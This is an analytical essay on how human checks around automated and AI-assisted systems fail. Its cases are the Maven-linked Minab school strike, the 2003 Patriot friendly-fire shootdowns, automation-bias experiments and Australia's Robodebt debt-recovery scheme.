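Commanders and developers stress that people make the final selection. Chabrier-Montijo writes that the detection models assist image analysts and don't replace them. Probasco describes a system that sends each request through the chain of command for approval. Albergotti found no sign that the military or Palantir wants to take people out of the process. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, said in March that AI tools help leaders "cut through the noise" and make better decisions faster.

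Critics reply that someone or something has to decide what counts as noise. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that decision-support systems can weaken human judgement when people have too little time or information to question the output, even if a person formally makes the decision. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking only whether an AI made a mistake is too narrow, because AI can spread existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgements. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that a target is military.

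These positions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns who has authority at the approval step and the other what happened in earlier steps. Two reported strikes show how both can be true.

During the 2019 US raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi takes this account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

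The commander made the decision, as the military's defenders would say, but he faced it only because an algorithm had flagged the vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the algorithm correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and a test of detection accuracy would count that as a success. The fatal mistake was to conclude that the people inside were a threat, and an image model that recognises vehicles provides no evidence about that. The record doesn't show what else the commander knew, so outsiders can't tell whether he relied too heavily on the detection.

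### The school at Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182, most of them children. Several news organisations have cited US officials confirming American involvement. The school shares a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which Just Security describes as a lawful target.

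The attack workflow probably began with an entry in a database, not a satellite detection. Former officials told Albergotti that the naval compound would have been a *deliberate* target, one that planners select in advance, and that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. If so, the first row of the table above doesn't apply.

That entry was out of date. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its replacement is years late.

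There were later chances to catch the mistake. Sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed warnings that information on possible targets was badly out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were built into the software for developing targets. US procedure also includes an optional check on the underlying intelligence, called target vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

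This evidence supports the claim that people made the decisions, though hardly in the way its supporters intend, because those people included the ones who bypassed the warnings. Albergotti's sources blame humans and say AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. Even an internet search could have revealed the school.

Later reports describe a larger role for AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) summarises another Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's internal inquiry blamed excessive trust in AI, old intelligence and late updates to satellite images. Both are second-hand accounts of findings that the Pentagon hasn't published.

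If they are correct, they are consistent with the account of the old database entry, since Maven could have recommended the site because the database listed it as a naval facility. An officer who saw both the recommendation and the database entry might then count one source as two, as could happen with the chip maker's briefings.

Speed may have mattered less at Minab than critics suggest. Albergotti's sources say human reviewers would normally check such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If 20 reviewers had split the first day's 1,000 targets and worked two eight-hour days, they would have had about 19 minutes per target, which is plenty for an internet search. The number of reviewers isn't public, and they may also have had the next day's targets to check. But even with enough time, a reviewer who believes the record is sound may not search.

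Speed does matter to the total harm in a campaign. Let N be the number of targets a force strikes, u the share of its records that are dangerously wrong, and v the share of wrong records that reviewers catch. The expected number of mistaken strikes is

mistaken strikes = N × u × (1 − v)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one record in 500 is wrong. A force that can strike only 2,000 targets, and whose reviewers catch 80% of the wrong records, will make 0.8 mistaken strikes on average. If faster software lets it strike 10,000 targets, but its hurried reviewers catch only half of the wrong records, it will make 10 on average, even though the software introduced no errors of its own. Lawfare makes the same argument without numbers, warning that AI can magnify old sources of error as well as create new ones. The calculation assumes that the force uses the added speed to strike more targets.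 If it struck the same 2,000 and spent the saved time on checking, the software would reduce the harm.

Central Command has reportedly adopted part of that idea. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the command tightened its procedures after the strike and made more use of AI to verify intelligence. Some targeting experts also want software to compare each target automatically with public services such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person. Because this check would use a source outside the target database, it could catch errors that additional people checking the database would miss, but it would not stop a commander from bypassing the warning.

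### Would taking the system apart have helped?

Examining only the steps that use AI would probably have missed the danger at Minab, because the fault began in an old database. Recording that "analysts review each target" would probably have missed it too, even though the statement was apparently true. An engineer would have had a better chance of finding the danger by asking where each record came from, when anyone last confirmed it, and which other systems held information about the same place. The last question would have led to the analyst's unread note.

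The engineer would also have to ask who could override a warning, whether they could do it for a whole list at once, and who would find out. A warning that commanders can dismiss in bulk looks the same on a workflow diagram as one that stops the process until somebody checks the building.

However, the weaknesses in the records could be found without mapping Maven. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in the database in 2020, six years before the strike. A decomposition could have linked that known weakness to a system designed to act on the records much faster. There is no public evidence that anyone made that connection before the war.

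### What outsiders cannot check

By late November 2026 the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings on Minab, so outsiders can't establish whether Maven recommended the school, whether anyone vetted the target, or what the person who approved the strike saw and for how long. Some of the answers might be in the software. Probasco notes that Maven adjusts its display and the available data to each user's role and clearance, so two people discussing the same target may see different information. An investigator would need a record of what was on each person's screen, as well as a list of who approved what.

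No published accuracy figure covers the models, targets and weather of the Iran war. Older figures from exercises wouldn't establish how accurate Maven was in the war, since soldiers have seen performance change with the weather and developers update the models often. The number of earlier strikes in Iraq and Syria that relied on Maven's algorithms is classified.

Damage assessment, the last step of the workflow, also has gaps. After a strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in up to three stages. Cohen's sources said that analysts finished the first two within a week of the Minab attack, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, a full review of the images and other intelligence. They also said that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. But a US official told CNN that the independent inquiry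 was meant to replace the third stage, and was taking so long because the failures went back years.

Either way, commanders continued the campaign without the detailed feedback this step is meant to provide. Lewis told O'Connor that the greatest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than in whether a person or a machine decides.

Even a completed assessment may reveal little about the software. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, has reviewed hundreds of the US military's assessments of civilian harm and found that they don't examine the technology used to select the target. Central Command told Airwars it had no indication that AI played any part in a February 2024 strike that killed a young man, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. That may well be true, but his family can't check it using the published assessments.

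## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Much more is public about two older accidents with an automated weapon. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries, which defend against ballistic missiles and aircraft, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot's software classified threats using hand-written rules, not machine learning, and a person was nominally in or on the loop both times, so neither an opaque model nor the lack of a human can explain what went wrong.

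### Two friendly aircraft

In the early hours of 23 March, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for them. The Tornado did not reply to an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a British Board of Inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence and killed the pilot and navigator.

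Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades and helped the Army study the accidents, describes what happened next in *Patriot Wars*. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the software in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it, but had crews keep their launchers on standby so nothing could fire. On 2 April the software displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director, the officer controlling the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

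He only wanted to prepare. But standby, the safeguard that commanders added after the first accident, was the one thing preventing an automatic launch. It helped to cause the second accident because it made his routine order, in effect, an order to fire. He either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. The missile's seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, found an F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died (The Register, 2004).

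### From radar to launch

Patriot's workflow begins with sensing. The radar tracked a real aircraft in the Tornado accident, but the F/A-18 accident began with a false track, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. Ding explains in *Machine Failing* (2024) that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks".

The next step is identification of friend or foe, the exchange of coded queries and replies. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted version "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Tornado's transponder, the device that replies, had a fault, probably in its power supply. It had passed a check before take-off, and some power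 failures gave the aircrew no warning. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery hadn't loaded it.

The software then classified the track by comparing its flight path and other features, including the missing reply, with programmed criteria. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The British board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Nothing in the board's account suggests that the software misapplied the criteria, so testing the program against its specification might have found no fault. Someone also needed to check whether the specification was suitable for the airspace over Kuwait.

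The crew's display showed a symbol for a missile. The Defense Science Board lists displays among the features that were poorly suited to the war but gives no details, and its full report is secret. The crew had little other information because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

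The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The training focused more on generic threats than on Iraq's own weapons or on spotting false alarms. The Ministry of Defence says that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft. The crew may also have taken the missing reply as confirmation of the software's classification, although that classification was already partly based on it.

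The last step is firing. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to launch in self-defence, and the British board judged those rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft once the software had misclassified it. In the F/A-18 shootdown, this step failed because of the order to make the launchers ready.

Another fault lay outside Patriot's workflow. The Tornado's crew followed the published procedure for returning to base, but the people who wrote it hadn't allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. An engineer who broke only the Patriot system into its parts would have missed this fault.

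Every weakness was more dangerous because real targets were rare. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles. The crews mistakenly engaged friendly aircraft twice, which is about once per 20,000 sorties but 18% of their 11 engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the crews had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been 0.2%. The Defense Science Board similarly argues that largely automatic operation would be necessary against a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a war with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

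The panel still called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage.

### Accident analysis by system theory

Investigators can easily stop at the fault that looks worst. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors, and defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

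Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) is one way to avoid ending an investigation too early. It is the accident-investigation counterpart of the STPA hazard analysis applied earlier to the analysts' language model. Investigators first gather the basic facts, including the loss, the hazard and the sequence of events. They then map who controlled what and what feedback they had. They ask what safety responsibility each person or component had, what part each played in the loss, and why. Next, they look for flaws in the whole structure, such as missing feedback or poor coordination, and finally they recommend changes.

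The "why" matters most, because it turns an error into something that an organisation can correct. For the Patriot accidents, the findings of the British board and Hawley suggest these answers:

| Who | Part in the accident | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the classification rules | Wrote criteria that a landing aircraft could meet | They wanted to cover missiles from every country |
| Route planners | Sent aircraft past Patriot batteries | Planning and communication had broken down |
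| Tornado crew | Flew without a working transponder | They didn't know about the fault |
| Patriot crew | Fired at the Tornado | Their screen, training and rules all supported firing |
| Tactical director | Ordered launchers to ready | He didn't know, or forgot, that they would fire |

At the Software Engineering Institute, Walsh and Schulker (2025) applied these ideas to AI incidents in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*. They first examined 100 cases of harm or near misses from a public database and found only seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death, injury and property damage, and others included lost freedom, income or benefits. None of the losses or hazards was specific to AI, although the unsafe actions that led to them could be.

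They then applied CAST in detail to one case, a health system that used a machine-learning model to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Its developers wanted to predict medical need but trained the model to predict costs, using old insurance claims. Some groups use fewer medical services than they need, so the model underestimated their needs. Black patients in the programme were sicker than white patients with the same score.

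The model enrolled patients above the 97th percentile automatically and referred those above the 55th to doctors. Doctors were therefore involved in many of the decisions, but Walsh and Schulker conclude that the doctors trusted the model and had biases similar to the model's. Doctors, administrators and engineers all lacked feedback on how the model's decisions turned out. The recommendations include predicting a better measure of health, such as the number of chronic conditions, and publishing results by group.

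An earlier study had already found the racial disparity, so CAST helped explain the problem but didn't discover it. The analysis also doesn't show that another method would have missed the same causes. It does support the general conclusion that a human in the loop doesn't eliminate risk, since even an unhurried reviewer will approve the model's mistake if she makes the same one.

### Why people follow a wrong machine

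Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. It can cause errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice.

Hawley considers excessive trust in automation a major contributor to the Patriot accidents, and the Army had certainly encouraged that trust. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no evidence against the software's classification, so a sceptical crew might have fired too. Ding also doubts that more experienced operators would have reduced the risk much, because they would have had so little time and information.

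Experiments can separate trust from lack of evidence, because the researchers control what people see. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. Some trials had no advice, for comparison.

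People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those with the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an operator worse, although the researchers compared people with different backgrounds and didn't train anyone.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in 2025 and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier trials with AI advice, where participants could check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. These figures include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3%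 and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Only about half the advice was correct, so this would mean that people rejected correct advice roughly nine times in ten. The figure is weak evidence of aversion because it probably includes many people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had nothing to change.

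The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is more convincing, but military training may not be the cause. In practice rounds the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is close to chance, so the public had more reason to take advice. The adjusted rates allow for practice scores, but the two groups took the test three years apart, and AI tools became much more familiar in that time. The cadets also weren't under the pressure of believing that a missile was coming towards them.

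Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested, against 4.6% when it wasn't. The adviser was wrong just as often in both cases, so the description gave cadets no good reason to trust it more, although Kahn and colleagues regard the difference as good calibration. This bears on Patriot because an army that tells its crews to trust a system can create the same problem.

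Other evidence suggests that automation bias depends heavily on the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did their usual work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found that time pressure had no consistent effect.

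### Patriot and Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system. The two systems have very similar functions, and both can identify a threat and fire without human action. But the Army and Navy used them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each track and warned them that the equipment could be wrong. The sailors could identify tracks by hand even when the software was in an automatic mode.

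The Navy's approach didn't prevent a worse accident in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian vessels, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The CSET researchers take this as evidence that people who have learned to be sceptical of a system can also fail to trust it when it is right.

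Ding puts more blame on the design. By one reconstruction, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and assigned its old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. A sailor who asked about the old number would then have received data on a descending aircraft. If this is what happened, the crew received correct data about the wrong aircraft rather than rejecting correct data about the airliner. An alert about the changed number might have helped more than greater trust in the system.

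An assessor can't judge a human check from the software's capabilities alone, since the two services had quite different people working with almost the same software. Two services and a handful of accidents are too few to establish which approach is safer.

### What to record about a human check

An assessor who writes "operator approves launch" has recorded only that somebody is there. To judge whether that person could stop a mistake, she also needs to know how much time they have, what independent information they can see, what their training prepares them for, and whether they have the authority to refuse. For three of the checks described above, the record would look like this:

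| Human check | Time | Independent information | Training | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew decide whether to fire at the Tornado | About a minute | Almost none | To react quickly and trust the system | They could wait |
| Tactical director decides whether to make launchers ready | Not reported | None reported | Left him unsure of, or able to forget, what the order would do | He could leave them on standby |
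| Vincennes crew identify the airliner | About four minutes | Correct data, but confusing to use | Little experience of Aegis under stress | The captain could hold fire |

The last column shows why the authority to refuse is not enough. Somebody had that authority in all three cases, so a diagram that marked only authority would have shown three safeguards.

The four conditions work like links in a chain. Let t be the share of errors for which the person has enough time, i the share of those for which they also have contrary information, k the share of those that they then recognise, and a the share of recognised errors that they can act on. The share they stop is

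errors stopped = t × i × k × a

Suppose, using invented values, that the four conditions are 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 1. The person then stops about 16% of errors. Perfect training would raise k to 1 but would raise the share of errors stopped only to 18%. Supplying contrary information for 80% of errors would raise that share to 65%. An assessor should therefore find the weakest condition before recommending more training, which is often the easiest recommendation to make.

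Design can improve the conditions. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations helped when they made the output easy to check, but in other studies they increased over-reliance. Deciding first would suit an analyst who has an hour better than a crew that has a minute.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. The Patriot case supports this only in part. The crew couldn't rewrite the classification rules, but the Army could have delivered their communications equipment before putting them on duty.

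Changing one condition can also damage another. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This gave the decision to people with a wider view of the sky, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask permission. Hawley says the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily there were no more missiles to shoot at. He also accepts that operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed in a mass attack.

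### How much was visible beforehand?

Once people know how an accident ended, the faulty step looks obvious. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The launch crew probably believed they had fired at a ballistic missile, and they had done what the Army trained them to do. The same objection applies to any tidy account of the accidents, including one organized by workflow step. An engineer examining Patriot in 2002 would have seen dozens of possible weaknesses without knowing which ones would lead to deaths.

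The objection is strongest for the ghost tracks, which Ding accepts would have been hard to discover during development. It is much weaker for the Tornado, because testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and the Army neither corrected the fault nor covered it in training. Pilots were afraid to fly near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often.

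Hawley had also warned about automatic operation in a 1992 paper. He recalls an Army investigator telling him that it "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in Iraq. He has an obvious interest in that story, but he also says that specialists in human performance are good at predicting the kinds of error people will make and bad at predicting when or how often.

A record of time, information, training and authority would have the same limit. It would have shown which checks were weak, but not which battery would have an accident. On the day the crew that shot down the Tornado went on duty, an assessor could have filled in this record for them. But about 60 Patriot units took part in the war, and many probably had the same short decision times and the same training without ever firing at a friendly aircraft.

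The Army later increased oversight of launch decisions and taught crews to question the software's classifications, but it didn't lengthen their training much. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script.

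## Robodebt: a welfare system that failed outside its algorithm

Like Patriot's threat classification, Australia's automated debt-recovery scheme, known as Robodebt, followed hand-written rules, and its central calculation was a single division. The federal government used the scheme from July 2015 to November 2019 to reclaim welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, puts the unlawful demands at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The average was about A$4,070 per person.

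The scheme used no machine learning, so strictly speaking it was not an AI-enabled system. It is still a good test of decomposition because anyone could check its arithmetic by hand. The harm can't be blamed on an opaque model, so its main cause has to lie in the data, the law or the people around the calculation.

### Before and after automation

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, investigated how the scheme worked and who knew about its faults. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), compares the scheme with earlier practice.

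Australian welfare recipients report their income each fortnight, and their benefits depend on that fortnight's income. Employers report pay to the tax office by the year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had used software for some years to compare the two sets of figures. A mismatch gave an officer a reason to review the person's file, but didn't create a debt alone.

| Step | Earlier practice | Robodebt |
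|---|---|---|
| Match data | Software compares tax-office figures with declared income | The same |
| Choose cases | About 20,000 files a year, those most likely to involve large overpayments | 866,857 possible overpayments from three past years |
| Check the file | An officer looks for an explanation | Nobody does |
| Contact the recipient | The officer tries to settle the mismatch with them | A letter sends them to a website to explain it |
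| Get missing pay records | The officer requires them from the employer | The recipient has to find them |
| Work out fortnightly income | From those records, with averaging in limited circumstances | By averaging, unless the recipient supplies other figures that the department accepts |
| Issue a debt notice | After the officer's review | Automatically, often with a 10% penalty |
| Collect | Recovery may follow | Deductions from benefits, debt collectors, seizure of tax refunds |

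Before Robodebt, an officer was in the loop and needed evidence that a debt existed. Robodebt instead put the recipient on the loop, so a debt followed unless they stepped in. This shifted the burden of proof to the recipient, who now needed evidence that the debt didn't exist.

The government expected to save money by removing the officers. The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. In September 2016 Human Services began sending 20,000 letters a week, about as many cases as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. Many of the new cases were also weaker, because officers had already reviewed the most promising files from the same years.

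The fault existed before automation, which made it much larger. In 2015, before there was a website, staff ran a version of the scheme by hand, and they too relied on the tax-office figures when a recipient didn't respond.

### From one number to 26

The rule for estimating income was

averaged fortnightly income = earnings in the period ÷ number of fortnights in the period

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 and correctly reports earning nothing. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 that year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, this is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income every time she reported none.

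The size of her alleged debt depends on the benefit rules. If an invented benefit pays A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200, an averaged income of A$1,000 would reduce it to A$200. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total, and the penalty raises this to A$5,720, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but this doesn't offset the overpayment error because she claimed no benefits then.

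The same formula would have given the right answer with more precise dates. If the employer had reported that she worked only until December, the system could have divided A$26,000 by 13 fortnights and raised no false debt. But employers didn't have to state the period more precisely than the financial year, because the tax office needed only an annual total. That was far too coarse for calculating a benefit that depends on fortnightly income.

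Exact dates wouldn't have helped somebody whose shifts changed from week to week. Peter Whiteford, who analysed official data for the commission, found that almost no recipients with earnings had completely stable incomes, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Many were also on benefits for only part of a year. On Austaxpolicy, he points out that averaging works particularly badly for students because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

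The software also had ordinary bugs. It sometimes counted the same earnings twice when an employer's name appeared in two forms, and sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. Human Services could have fixed all of them and still sent the woman a demand for money she didn't owe.

### Legal authority at each step

A government can't simply decide that a calculation creates a debt. Some law has to authorise each step that takes information or money from a person, so a workflow for a public agency is incomplete without that authority. Robodebt had problems at four steps:

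| Step | What the law required | What the department had |
|---|---|---|
| Tax office shares income data | A purpose connected with administering social security law | Doubtful, because the tax office probably didn't know how Human Services would use the data |
| Letter demands an explanation | A formal notice under the relevant act | Letters with the words "You need to tell us" that cited no such power |
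| Averaged income becomes a debt | Evidence of income in the actual fortnight | An average |
| Department adds a 10% penalty | Evidence that the recipient had failed to report a change in income | An assumption based on the average |

The courts decided the cases on the issue in the third row. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Murphy (2021) declared that a debt decision was invalid if four conditions all held. The person's benefit depended on fortnightly income. The government assumed that this income was higher than the person had reported. Its only evidence for this was tax-office data, with nothing to show that the person's earnings were steady. And it had calculated the income figure by averaging those data over a longer period.

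The declaration doesn't forbid averaging. If payslips had shown that somebody earned the same amount every fortnight, the average would have fairly summarised evidence the department already held. The fault lay in the inference between two steps, where the department treated a person's annual income as proof of what they earned in a particular fortnight.

### The recipient as a touchpoint

The recipient's chance to explain would look like a safeguard on a workflow diagram. Officials later relied on it when they told the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, that they used averaging only when people had failed to provide information.

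This safeguard was weak when assessed with the record used for the Patriot crews, which covers time, information, training and authority. Recipients had the authority to correct the figure, but they needed payslips from up to five years earlier, and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Nobody had tested the website's screens on users. Human Services also left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to make people respond online.

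Recipients could correct an error only if they knew Human Services had written to them. The department used the last address on its records or an online account, though many people had stopped receiving benefits years before. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% responded. The rest couldn't correct anything, which limited how many errors this check could catch. If half of those who responded had the right payslips and managed to submit them, recipients would have corrected only about 20% of the errors.

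Even responding to the letter could cause a false debt. The letter asked people to confirm their employer's name and the amount they had earned in the stated period. The woman in the example would have seen A$26,000 for the year, recognised it as correct and clicked to confirm. The system would then have averaged that amount across the year, and nobody had warned her that this would misstate her earnings for each fortnight.

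Much of the harm came from how the department treated people who didn't respond. In the earlier process, officers could ask the employer if a recipient couldn't explain a mismatch, but Robodebt used the average and raised a debt. If the rule had been to raise no debt without further evidence, the government might have saved less, but none of the 60% who didn't respond would have received a false demand. An assessor who lists an affected person as a touchpoint should therefore record what share of people will respond and what happens to the rest.

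### What would have exposed the fault?

Examining the algorithm probably wouldn't have exposed the failure. In April 2017 the Ombudsman published an investigation that included the scheme's business rules. He concluded that the rules accurately reflected law and policy, and that the debts were accurate given the information available to the department. This was close to a real test of reviewing the rules, and the scheme passed. The test was flawed, though, because officials had misled him about the legal advice and Human Services staff had contributed heavily to his report.

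A list of workflow steps would have helped only if it was specific. The entry "The system compares incomes and calculates overpayments" would be true and would fit on MITRE's interview form, but it leaves out the averaging. An engineer who recorded the inputs and outputs of each step would have seen that the averaging step took in one annual figure and produced 26 fortnightly ones. Many patterns of earnings can add up to the same annual total, so the step must have relied on an assumption about how the income was spread over the year. The engineer could then have asked what supported that assumption.

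Finding the other two faults required different questions. To find the missing legal basis, somebody had to compare each step with the act that was supposed to authorise it. MITRE's chart of assurance needs includes compliance, so an interviewer using it would at least have raised the subject, but a senior official might have replied that the scheme needed no new legislation, as Cabinet was told. Finding the weakness in the human check required talking to recipients or their advocates, but Human Services consulted no outside group with an interest in welfare.

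A better statement of the mission would also have helped. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, which reproduces passages from the commission's main chapters, decision-makers measured success by completed reviews and savings. A false debt that somebody paid counted towards both. If the mission had been to recover money people actually owed, the same payment would have counted as a failure.

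### People had already found it

Government staff identified the problems with averaging before the scheme existed, without using a formal method. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, and policy staff warned that the resulting debts might be wrong.

In February 2015 Human Services told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, agreed that the two departments should develop the proposal and work on the legal changes. By early March the draft for Cabinet said that no new legislation was needed. It didn't mention averaging and claimed that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

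The pilots then provided a second warning. If 60% of people didn't respond, about 520,000 of the 866,857 planned reviews would end in debts based on averages, which would probably be inaccurate. Human Services launched the website without properly evaluating the pilots. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had dealt with, which was worse than the pilots had suggested.

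Staff objected as well, but senior managers left these objections out of their 2016 briefings to the minister. In January 2017 a whistle-blower reported that the system was double-counting income, and that officers weren't allowed to check its results against evidence people had already supplied. The department publicly called the claims incorrect while introducing a manual check that partly confirmed them. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that the next month an employee named Taylor, worried that the head of the department was being misled, emailed her about "a very dramatic change" in how staff calculated debts.

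Outside checks failed for different reasons. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier legal advice, Social Services gave him the 2014 document and falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the scheme to let recipients correct the figures, although this had always been part of the plan. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual decisions, repeatedly ruled that an average couldn't prove a debt. Human Services recalculated those particular debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do this quietly because the tribunal didn't publish first-level decisions. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised, in a draft, that averaging was not permissible, but the departments never asked for a final version.

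In November 2019, almost five years after the first warning, the government stopped raising debts on averages alone. Two months earlier, its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, had confirmed that the method was unsound.

How much of this was deliberate is still partly in dispute. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The royal commission then uncovered documents that weakened incompetence as an explanation. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.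 The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions weren't admissible in a criminal court.

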